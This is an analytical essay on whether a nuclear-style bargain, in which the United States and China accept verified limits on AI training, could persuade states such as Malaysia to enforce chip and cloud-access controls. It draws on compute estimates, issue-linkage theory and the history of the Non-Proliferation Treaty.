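# Can arms-control bargains build coalitions to enforce limits on AI computing power and model weights?

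## The bargain and the argument for it

Under an arms-control bargain over artificial intelligence, the leading powers, at present the United States and China, would accept verified limits on the AI systems they may build. In return, other states would help stop anyone else from acquiring what the limits forbid. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. For AI, such a bargain so far exists only in researchers' drafts.

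Suppose the United States and China agree to train no AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and to let each other check. Malaysia, which hosts large data centres but trains none of the world's leading models, then agrees that its customs service will stop shipments of advanced chips to buyers outside the agreement, and that its data-centre operators will refuse to rent those buyers computing time over the internet.

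The promise about renting matters as much as the promise about shipments. The compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that a company can use AI chips, unlike missiles, from another country without owning them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, the Chinese company ByteDance legally uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, although American rules keep it from buying such hardware for use in China. In the imagined agreement ByteDance would be an insider, but a firm from a state that had refused to sign could rent the same machines unless Malaysia blocked it.

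The two leaders need this help because restraint by them alone would not work for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how quickly others would catch up. If the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are guesses about a changing field, but it is hard to dispute that others would eventually close the gap. It is much less clear whether the leaders' own restraint can help win the cooperation of a country like Malaysia.

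### Chips, training and weights

Compute usually means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the work those chips do. A finished model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of learned numbers with hundreds of billions or trillions of entries in the largest systems. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. In practice this means repeatedly multiplying enormous grids of numbers, as a computing researcher explains in Business Standard's *What are AI chips, and why does Nvidia dominate the global market?*. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The best chips now perform more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per second.

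Even at that speed, the strongest models need a great many chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip working at a quadrillion operations a second would need almost 16,000 years for that. Finishing in a hundred days would take about 58,000 such chips running continuously, and more in practice, because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Training compute for frontier language models has also risen roughly fivefold each year since 2020, which pushes up the cost. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster of machines costing over $20 billion.

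A newcomer also can't easily find another supplier. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. That bottleneck is the main reason anyone thinks states could control AI the way they control enriched uranium.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, has roughly 120 billion weights, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training. Producing each word fragment takes at most around two operations per weight, or some 240 billion operations. The model would have to produce about twenty trillion fragments before running it had used as much computation as training it did. Stored at half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits in the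 memory of one Nvidia H100, the chip the field uses as its standard unit of computing power.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a quadrillion operations a second each, they would need ten years to train gpt-oss-120B, but they could run several copies of the trained model immediately.

This asymmetry has a limit because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it does not. A company with hundreds of millions of customers therefore needs a huge number of chips to serve them, and so would a state that wanted to use AI agents across its economy or army. Control over chips can restrict who trains a frontier model and who uses one on a large scale, but it does much less to restrict a small group that already has the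 weights.

### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) currently estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes for itself. The gap is widening, as the American share of newly acquired compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is much lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

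Older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China still circulate widely. They come from an Epoch AI survey that compared the performance of large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025. A cluster count for October 2025, in the *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues, gives the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and only 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the cluster count seems to have covered less than a tenth of the hardware. China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may be due as much to the change of method as to any real change there.

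Location is also an imperfect guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's users may be in another country, since many of the largest systems are open to remote customers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On the American side, a cap on training would therefore bind a fairly small number of firms, some of whose data centres are in other countries.

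On these figures the two leading powers hold more than four fifths of the compute, but a deal between them would still leave much to do, because much of the machinery for producing more chips is elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as producers on whose cooperation American chip controls depend. The states enforcing the bargain therefore include makers of chips and chip-making equipment as well as hosts like Malaysia. The makers' role grows over time because new chips quickly outnumber old ones in computing power. World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's count, and if that pace continued, the chips that existed at signature would provide less than a third of the total a year later.

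### Linkage and its neighbours

Scholars of nuclear weapons distinguish the growth of existing arsenals from the spread of weapons to new holders. In AI, growth means the United States and China training ever stronger models, and spread means anyone else obtaining a comparable model, by training it or acquiring the weights. Under the bargain, the United States and China would limit growth in return for help against spread.

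Growth and spread are more closely tied in AI than they are with warheads, because anyone who copies a file of weights has the whole model. Each advance at the frontier therefore raises what a single theft or publication can give away. Better methods also make it cheaper to build a model that matches earlier frontier models. The Stanford report describes OLMo 3.1 Think, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. A cap on the leaders would slow spread somewhat even if no third state acted, because there would be less to copy. It would not stop methods from improving, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well.

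In diplomacy, linkage means making one concession conditional on another. A plain ban could forbid the same conduct, but each state would have to obey it regardless of what the others had given up. Linkage may encourage states to join an agreement, but it also gives them a reason to leave if another state breaks its commitments. If the United States resumed large training runs under a linked agreement, for example, Malaysia could fairly reopen its data centres to any customer.

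Export controls imposed by one country involve no such exchange. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China without accepting any limit on American training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that these controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments diverted through third countries, and keep restricted buyers from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of this. A willing host government could provide much of it, which gives other countries a reason to offer it something in return. Several countries could also run a common control list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this option but cautions that such an arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later changes its mind.

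In a sale of access, the buyer gets chips for money or favours and nobody accepts a limit. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a vendor's briefing, describes American policy in 2026 as such a sale, with leading chips allowed to go to China if the US Treasury receives a 25% cut. Sales of access can be hard to distinguish from linkage, because draft agreements also offer access to permitted AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. A state might sign only to get that access, and we could not then tell from its signature whether the leaders' restraint had influenced it.

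### Five premises

The argument for the bargain needs all of the following to be true, at least in good part.

1. Reductions by the leading powers make other states readier to enforce rules against spread. This is the linkage hypothesis.
2. The parties can verify the reductions for as long as the reductions must last, which in the draft by Scher and colleagues could be decades.
3. The members can keep advanced chips and model weights from outsiders.
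4. Penalties change what proliferators do.
5. The leading powers and the enforcing states want the deal.

Only the linkage hypothesis is unique to this bargain. A worldwide ban would also need verification, control, penalties and governments willing to sign it. A sceptic can reject the hypothesis and keep everything else, and Scher and colleagues rely on it very little. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, drawn by the influence of the United States and China and by access to AI, with economic sanctions available if needed. They argue that the leaders should stop because the leaders' own systems threaten everyone, whether or not stopping persuades anybody. For a reader who worries only about spread, however, the whole case for reductions depends on the hypothesis, because without it Washington and Beijing could press or pay Malaysia to accept limits while they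 continued training.

Someone could also accept the linkage hypothesis but deny that verification will work. The hypothesis is about how states would respond to restraint they believed in. If inspectors cannot tell a capped programme from a hidden one, the leaders cannot credibly offer restraint, and the hypothesis may be true but have no practical use.

The premises on control and on penalties can partly substitute for each other. If no chips leaked, there would be few proliferators to punish, and if penalties were frightening enough, leaks would matter less. So a sceptic about sanctions still has to show that control is too weak to work without them. Someone could also accept only half of the third premise, believing that states can control chips but not weights. The bargain could then still prevent new large-scale training runs, but anyone with a few chips could run any model already published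 or stolen.

The remaining premise is that governments want such an agreement, which a sceptic can doubt while accepting the others. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. This premise partly depends on the others, since a government that distrusts the inspections is unlikely to want the treaty. But it also raises a separate difficulty for the enforcing states. Abecassis and colleagues write that countries outside the two leaders face a choice between dependency, if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and weakness, if they hold back. Some are looking for an alternative. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reported that in September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to pool their computing power. A cap on the leaders would ease the fear of weakness by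 slowing the growth of their lead. It would do little about dependency, and a rule against new holders might make that dependency permanent.

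## Why limits on the powerful might bring others to enforce

A government that already fears dependence on American or Chinese AI has little reason to police the spread of the technology unless others offer it something in return. The theory of issue linkage, which economists and political scientists developed for trade and security talks, addresses when such an offer can produce an agreement.

Suppose, for illustration, that Malaysia would lose 5 units of whatever its government cares about by turning away outside customers, and that the United States would gain 8. Suppose also that the United States would lose 4 by limiting American training, and that Malaysia would gain 6. Neither government would act for free. But because each would give up something the other values more, trading one for the other leaves Malaysia 1 ahead and the United States 4 ahead, so both can sign.

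Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this reasoning from the economics of exchange. They also noticed that, in most of the publicised linkages of their time, a country that dominated one area seemed instead to be using its power there to extract concessions in another. If the United States threatened to cut off Malaysia's chips unless Malaysia policed its data centres, that would also be linkage, but the United States would not be accepting any limits on itself. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly explain the nuclear rules as collusion among great powers.

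Adding an issue can also wreck a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) finds that a new issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, meaning the terms that every party prefers to walking away. Suppose the United States also insists that Malaysia expel the Chinese firms that now rent machines there. Malaysia would lose 8 from this, and the United States would gain only 2. The whole deal would then leave Malaysia 7 worse off and the United States 6 better off, so Malaysia would refuse even if the United States handed over its entire gain.

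Each extra issue or party also makes the talks slower and more expensive. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, suggests that this is why governments link issues more often in regional agreements than in worldwide ones. An AI bargain would be hard to negotiate for the same reason, because it would need to include chipmakers and data-centre hosts in at least Asia and Europe.

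Linkage seems to help in practice, at least between allies. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, matched similar cases to compare successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement. But a trade concession goes only to the ally that signs, while a limit on AI training would also benefit countries that don't sign.

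### Benefits that nobody can withhold

If the United States and China stop building larger models, Malaysia is safer from those models whether or not it polices its own data centres. The same is true when other countries turn away a dangerous buyer. Economists call such a benefit a public good. The usual problem with public goods is free-riding, in which each country leaves the work to the others.

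The standard remedy is to tie the public good to a club good, a benefit that members can keep from outsiders. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) model this in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, with environmental protection as the public good and shared research as the club good. Identical countries first vote on whether to link the two negotiations, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

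Where linkage helps, the linked agreement has more members than the public-good agreement would have had alone, but no more than the club would have had. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 countries would enforce AI limits unprompted, and all 100 would accept access to permitted AI systems. If access requires enforcement, perhaps 60 would sign, which adds 40 countries to enforcement but removes 40 from the access club. In the model, countries vote for the link only if a former free-rider gains more from the wider enforcement than a club member loses from the smaller club.

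This is a good argument for offering access, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, but it raises a difficulty for the linkage hypothesis. Restraint by the leaders is itself a public good, so a state benefits from it even if it refuses to enforce. If restraint does persuade other states to enforce, it must do so in some other way.

### Knopf's search for the route

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Knopf tried to collect every argument for and against a connection between disarmament and nonproliferation. He sorted them into five groups of causes: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He compared the arguments but ran no statistical test, so his conclusions are judgements about which mechanisms are plausible, not measurements of their effects.

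The International Security summary *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* separates direct from indirect linkage. Under direct linkage, a nuclear power's conduct prompts another state to build weapons. Under indirect linkage, the nuclear powers' failure to disarm makes other states refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for a third state that already wanted weapons to get them. The AI bargain rests mostly on indirect linkage. Malaysia's role, for example, is to stop others, so American restraint doesn't have to change its mind about building a frontier model.

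Security sometimes links disarmament and nonproliferation. Indian elites, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason India needed its own. States also use international institutions to bargain over them. Scheinman (2020), in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, describes non-nuclear states withholding support for stronger rules as leverage for commitments on disarmament. One proposal that has stalled for years as a result would make the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, the legal standard for verification.

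The order of concessions also affects this leverage. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which a country that commits itself to free trade before talks on pollution may weaken its bargaining position in those talks. On one reading, something like this happened with the NPT. Thomas Graham, who had been President Clinton's representative on arms control, told Congress in 2012 that the non-nuclear states had wanted a nuclear test ban above all in return for their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. He said the bargain was still largely unfulfilled long after they agreed in 1995 to make the treaty permanent (House Armed Services Committee, *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013). Malaysia would have reason to ask for the limits before it starts enforcing, while Washington and Beijing would prefer that it enforce first.

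Knopf puts most weight on fairness, which involves both norms and psychology. The nuclear powers ask other states to accept new duties, such as tighter inspections, but have not kept their own side of the old bargain. People who feel cheated often react strongly, so Knopf thinks some governments may refuse to help enforce the treaty even though the spread of weapons would harm them. If restraint by the nuclear powers removes this grievance, it makes helping with enforcement more attractive, although the safety it brings also goes to states that don't help.

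Domestic politics makes such grievances hard to measure. Arms Control Today's *Time for a Systematic Analysis*, written as Barack Obama prepared to take office, warns that foreign-ministry officials may be more willing to blame American nuclear policy than their colleagues in energy or defence ministries are. A researcher who interviews only diplomats will probably overestimate how much the government as a whole cares about fairness.

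Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will, on balance, strengthen support for nonproliferation, though the effect is likely to be modest. Part of his reasoning is that no argument on either side applies everywhere, so the two are probably linked in some places. That is reasonable, but the effect could still be too small to justify what the leading powers would have to give up.

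### Ford's critique

Christopher Ford, a former American official, attacked this reasoning, which he called the "credibility thesis", in a series of papers and speeches. In *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the “Credibility Thesis”*, Ford (2009) questions two assumptions he finds in it. The first is that the nuclear powers, and the United States above all, lack credibility on disarmament. The second is that closing this gap would bring much broader support against proliferators.

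Ford's main evidence is the trend since the Cold War. In *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, Ford (2013) points out that while the United States cut its nuclear force by more than three quarters, a nuclear-armed rivalry emerged in South Asia, North Korea built weapons and Iran moved in the same direction. Tougher sanctions on Iran and North Korea did follow, but he attributes them to those countries' own provocations. In *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, Ford (2010) cites the example of Iran's secret enrichment plant near Qom, and doubts that President Obama's 2009 promise in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons won over Russia or China.

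Defenders answer that the cuts were meant to influence third countries. David Shorr, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, knew nobody who expected cuts to cause "a spontaneous change of heart" in Tehran or Pyongyang. He expected them to help draw in other countries and increase the pressure. This answers the objection based on the trend in proliferation, which is weak evidence of how willing third states were to help. It is a weaker answer to the objection based on sanctions, because sanctions are exactly the kind of help that indirect linkage should produce. Iran's conduct may have been necessary for the sanctions but not sufficient, and American restraint may have made some governments easier to persuade. That claim needs evidence from those governments' decisions.

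Ford also calls the thesis unfalsifiable. As long as any warheads remain, its supporters can blame them for every disappointment. He recalls senior diplomats from Brazil and South Africa telling him, in effect, that past cuts had earned no cooperation because the United States had made them for the wrong reasons. He argues that such a standard lets those who promise cooperation avoid ever delivering it.

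Knopf's account comes close to this standard, because he says non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs of an intention to give them up. But he can point to the thirteen practical steps that the NPT's members agreed on in 2000, which include a comprehensive test ban. In a private survey reported by Arms Control Today, diplomats from 16 non-nuclear states ranked the test ban and a halt to production of bomb material above further cuts. One could therefore carry out the listed steps and see what follows. Arms Control Today expects American ratification of the test ban to have little direct effect, because other states regard it as long overdue. This supports Ford's argument, since an overdue step earns less goodwill than a new concession.

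An AI bargain would begin without such a debt, and it could define the leaders' obligation more exactly. The NPT commits the nuclear powers to "pursue negotiations in good faith", language that a White House official wrote in 1969 was essentially hortatory and presented no problems. An AI bargain could instead set a numerical limit on training. If inspectors could show that no American or Chinese run exceeded it, Malaysia could hardly claim that the two countries had done nothing. It could still doubt their intentions, for instance if both kept building data centres suited to training far above the limit.

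### Neighbours and rivals

A different objection is that states seek dangerous weapons because of their neighbours, whatever the great powers do. Scheinman finds that security best explains the known nuclear cases. India, Pakistan and Israel had fought wars with regional adversaries, and North Korea presumably wanted protection from attack. He argues that a failure of arms control cannot explain the decision in any of these cases.

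Knopf replies that a regional rival may also be one of the recognised nuclear powers, as China is for India, so disarmament could matter greatly to one state and hardly at all to another. A simpler reply is that the objection concerns states that want the weapon, while the bargain needs help from states most of which don't. A government can be indifferent to American restraint when considering its own arsenal and still resent American conduct when asked to apply sanctions.

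A version of the objection still applies, because enforcing states have neighbours too. Scheinman thinks Arab states and Turkey are unlikely to forgo uranium enrichment, which can make fuel for reactors or bombs, unless Iran accepts similar limits. Similarly, if Malaysia turns away AI customers, a nearby country might take them. Malaysia might therefore care more about that country's promise to refuse them too than about an American promise to limit the size of training runs.

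### When restraint pushes the wrong way

Reverse linkage is the claim that reductions cause proliferation by weakening the protection allies rely on. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, told the 2012 hearing that the traditional danger came from rich, advanced countries with the means to build a bomb. He said these countries chose not to because they had confidence in American weapons, so he considered the arsenal America's most powerful nonproliferation tool. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution added that most of the thirty-odd countries able to run a weapons programme were close American allies.

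Schake also worried that other countries might find it attractive to match or overtake the United States if it cut its deployed weapons to 300, as some officials were considering. By her figures, China had about 250 weapons and Pakistan about 100. A cap on AI training could have the same effect, because it would stop the leaders from advancing while others approached their level.

Knopf takes the risk to allies seriously but thinks good diplomacy can contain it. A research project he led on security assurances found that the states receiving them tend to focus on their general relationship with the United States, the extent of defence cooperation and whether Washington consults them, rather than on the size of the American arsenal. The evidence in Arms Control Today is mixed. A 2006 survey for the Pentagon found that Australia, Japan, Turkey and NATO's newer members still considered American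 nuclear protection essential. Yet Australian and Japanese diplomats were among those who said in anonymous interviews that progress on disarmament would help them win over developing countries. Either the two governments were divided internally or they saw no conflict between some disarmament and continued protection.

For AI, the states to watch are Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which help make the chips and are close to China. If they believed a limit on American AI left them exposed, they would have a motive to build their own systems and unusual means to do it. A verified limit that bound China equally should worry them much less than a limit on America alone, but they would consider a shared limit that China could evade worse than no deal.

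### What it takes for a state to join

A single inequality captures an enforcing state's choice. The state joins if

p × B + R > C

where B is its benefit if enforcement succeeds, p is the amount that its joining adds to the chance of success, R is what it gets in return, and C is its cost. The numbers here are illustrative. Let B = 100, p = 0.02 and C = 5. Joining then brings an expected benefit of 0.02 × 100 = 2 at a cost of 5, and the state stays out unless R exceeds 3. It may care a great deal about stopping the spread of dangerous AI and still decline, because its own effort makes so little difference.

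Limits on the leading powers leave B and C roughly unchanged. A new holder of dangerous AI would still threaten Malaysia, and Malaysia would still lose the rent from customers it turned away. So the limits can help only by raising R or p.

Fairness and promised access both affect R. Suppose the leaders offer access to permitted AI worth 4, but Malaysia's government would lose political support worth 2 by joining a scheme that its public considers unfair. R is then 2, the total is 4, and Malaysia stays out. If limits on the United States and China remove the grievance, R rises to 4, the total becomes 6, and Malaysia joins.

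For one country, 2 more units of access would have had the same effect without any limits. But the leaders would have to provide more access for each new member, while one set of limits could remove the same grievance in thirty countries at once. Whether limits require less of the leaders depends on how many states really hold the grievance, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

The limits could also raise p by bringing in other states. A buyer shut out of chips needs only one open data-centre host with enough capacity. If ten such hosts exist and one closes, the buyer goes to another, so p is close to zero. If nine have already closed, the tenth decides whether the buyer gets computing power. In the example, Malaysia would join without a reward once p passed 0.05. So limits that persuaded a first group of states because they seemed fair could also bring in states that felt no grievance.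 But the last open host can also charge the most, so its C rises along with its p, and it may need a larger reward than any state before it.

### Would a leader really resume?

The leaders could try to raise R further by making their restraint conditional. Suppose the limits are worth 100 to Malaysia, and Washington announces that it will resume large training runs if Malaysia fails to enforce. If Malaysia believes this, the limits become part of what it gets for joining, so R rises by 100 and joining becomes an easy decision.

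A state probably shouldn't believe a threat from Washington to abandon its own limits unless that state helps enforce them. Resuming would release China from its limits too, so Washington would lose the whole agreement over a state whose help adds two percentage points to the chance of success. If Washington had stopped because it feared its own AI systems, resuming would also bring back that danger. Ford makes a similar point about the opposite threat, when non-nuclear states hint that they will tolerate proliferation unless the nuclear powers disarm. He compares this to playing chicken with yourself, because the spread of weapons would ruin the cause of disarmament first.

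A leader's threat to abandon the limits is easier to believe if it never wanted them and accepted them only in exchange for help. But then Malaysia has to wonder whether the leader is looking for an excuse to abandon them. *The Strategy of Non-proliferation* (2011) likens the nuclear powers' pledge to disarm to the Cold War threat to attack on an ally's behalf, because both were hard to believe but the United States had to keep them credible. Inspections can make a promise of restraint more believable, but not a threat to abandon it.

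Taking access away from a state that doesn't enforce is a more proportionate and more believable punishment. But linking issues does not automatically create more pressure. Conconi reports a result by Bernheim and Whinston that linking punishments achieves nothing when the parties and the two issues are alike and independent, because a cheat who will lose both benefits may as well cheat on both. Linking helps only if the punishment for breaking one agreement is larger than needed to deter cheating on it. Suppose Malaysia gains 3 from renting to outsiders and loses 2 in cooperation, while it gains 1 from breaking the terms of its AI access and loses 4. If the agreements are separate, Malaysia breaks the first and keeps the second. If breaking either ends both, Malaysia would gain 4 and lose 6 by cheating on both, so it keeps both. But if the access were worth less, so that Malaysia lost only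 1.5 by breaking its terms, it would gain 4 and lose 3.5 by cheating on both. It would then break even the access agreement, which it would have kept on its own.

Even if the leaders had no wish to punish anyone, every government would believe that they might resume training if an outsider built a system above the limit, because the leaders would then have their own security reasons to do so. Malaysia slightly lowers the chance of this by enforcing. If its help raises the probability that the limits survive by 0.02, and the limits are worth 100 to it, R rises by 2. Added to the original 2 from enforcement, that makes 4, which is less than the cost of 5, so even a government that believed all of this would want something more before it signed.

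## Whether nuclear restraint led other states to enforce

Nuclear powers have combined restraint, or the promise of it, with requests for help against proliferation at least four times: in 1963, in 1968, in 1995 and 2000, and in 2009–10. If the linkage hypothesis is right, other states should have become more willing to enforce each time. The record is hard to interpret because the nuclear powers often offered only promises when other states wanted cuts, and because those states usually had their own reasons for what they did.

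### 1963: the test ban and China's bomb

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which they used to keep developing new warheads. More than a hundred states signed within months, but France and China refused.

President Kennedy also told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating the test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear weapons programme or accept American action against it. The history magazine Origins describes a similar approach to the Soviet ambassador, asking whether the Soviet Union would let American bombers destroy China's nuclear sites.

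Burr and Richelson (2000/01), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to examine how far Kennedy was prepared to go to make China comply with the test ban. William Foster, who ran the American arms-control agency, told a historian in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" to that end. Foster said Kennedy would even have sacrificed a planned nuclear force shared with European allies. Burr and Richelson think Harriman's instructions covered joint military action if political pressure failed, but the historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had anything that specific in mind.

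Khrushchev offered nothing when Harriman raised the subject, and would not even admit to being worried, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The embassy's telegram about the conversation is dated 27 July 1963, two days after the negotiators initialled the test ban. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

This case is a poor test of the hypothesis. Khrushchev had already cut off nuclear help to China by 1960, so he had his own reasons to dislike its programme. But he was also competing with Beijing for leadership of the communist world, and an attack alongside the Americans would have confirmed what the Chinese were saying about him. Kennedy may also have been asking for a bombing raid, or at least for silence about one, and a government that refuses such a request might still agree to inspect cargo.

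The episode is more useful as a warning about the leading states. The Soviet Union had just accepted the same limit as the United States, but this didn't make it a partner against a third country. The AI bargain needs the United States and China to agree on limits and then act together against outsiders, and agreement may not lead to joint action.

### 1968: the wording of Article VI

In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no article on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons objected that they alone were giving something up. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate that named measures, including an end to all nuclear tests. The superpowers accepted the duty in January 1968 but left out the list, and Sweden later got the words "at an early date" added.

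The final text of Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures relating to nuclear disarmament and to ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". The parties must also pursue negotiations on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control".

Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate, but not to reach an agreement or dismantle any weapon. Its phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. The duty to negotiate falls on every party, so a nuclear power can say that it is shared by states without nuclear weapons, such as Mexico. These states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian programmes. Acquiring a single bomb would break that promise, but nobody can say exactly when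 a nuclear power has breached Article VI. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions do not bind states.

In return, the nuclear powers got broad participation in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations. Many states joined before the mid-1980s, while the Soviet arsenal was still growing, so they did not need to see reductions first. They may have joined in the hope of later reductions, but the treaty also promised them civilian nuclear technology and bound their neighbours. US allies already had American protection, and many of the other members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

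The treaty's vague promise of disarmament may have helped attract members, but it also left them arguing over it for decades. Scheinman (2021) describes the relation between disarmament and nonproliferation as still unsettled after fifty years, with the parties in rigid camps. Washington and Beijing may prefer vague terms in an AI agreement for the same reason the superpowers did in 1968.

### 1995 and 2000: a permanent treaty and thirteen steps

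The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, and in return they agreed to principles that included a complete test ban by 1996, talks on ending production of bomb material, and systematic efforts to reduce their arsenals. The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Arab states wanted the resolution because Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

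The members made the treaty permanent without a vote. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect. By 2010, the Middle East resolution had received little serious attention for fifteen years, as Potter, Lewis and colleagues (2010) note in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*.

The nuclear powers promised more at the 2000 Review Conference, one of the meetings held every five years to examine the treaty. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle-sized states, helped members agree on thirteen practical steps. These included an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals completely, irreversible cuts, lower alert levels and the preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Under George W. Bush, the United States left that treaty in 2002 and opposed the test ban.

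In 1997, two years after the extension, the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which provided for stricter inspections. But other states may not have accepted these in return for the nuclear powers' promises. The agency had begun this work because inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and that discovery would have been a reason for better inspections whatever the nuclear powers had promised.

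The protocol's later history fits the hypothesis poorly. About twenty states had a protocol in force at the end of 2000, and nearly ninety did by the end of 2008. Most of this growth came after the United States had abandoned much of the thirteen steps. European Union members brought their protocols into force together in 2004, and new discoveries in Iran and Libya gave other governments a reason to act. Individual states were evidently willing to accept more inspection without new American restraint.

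They resisted making the protocol compulsory for everyone, and here the evidence fits the hypothesis better. The 2005 Review Conference, which followed the American retreat, spent more than half its time on procedural disputes and failed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR*, James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2010 that several states had blamed American nuclear policy for making it harder to accept a universal protocol. These states may have been sincere, or they may have used American policy as a convenient reason to refuse inspections they disliked anyway. Miller was also defending a new policy that their complaint supported.

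### 2009–10: the closest thing to a test

Barack Obama's government stated the linkage hypothesis openly and acted on it. In April 2010, a year after his Prague speech, he signed New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The previous treaty had allowed up to 2,200. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, had come out two days earlier. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members without them that kept their nonproliferation obligations, even in response to a chemical or biological attack. (It reserved the right to reconsider if the biological threat grew.)

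*Reviewing the Nuclear Posture Review* (Sagan and Vaynman, 2011) quotes the review's claim that by taking disarmament seriously, the United States could better "mobilize broad international support" for stronger nonproliferation measures. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made further concessions at the Review Conference in May 2010. She announced that the United States would disclose the size of its stockpile, which the Pentagon gave that day as 5,113 warheads, and promised to send Congress agreements to respect the nuclear-free zones in Africa and the South Pacific.

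Early in the administration, American and other Western officials hoped that all this would bring progress on Iran and North Korea, according to Potter and colleagues. In particular, they wanted the Additional Protocol to become the treaty's standard for verification and a condition for nuclear supplies. Several Western governments also wanted to make withdrawal from the treaty harder or give it more serious consequences.

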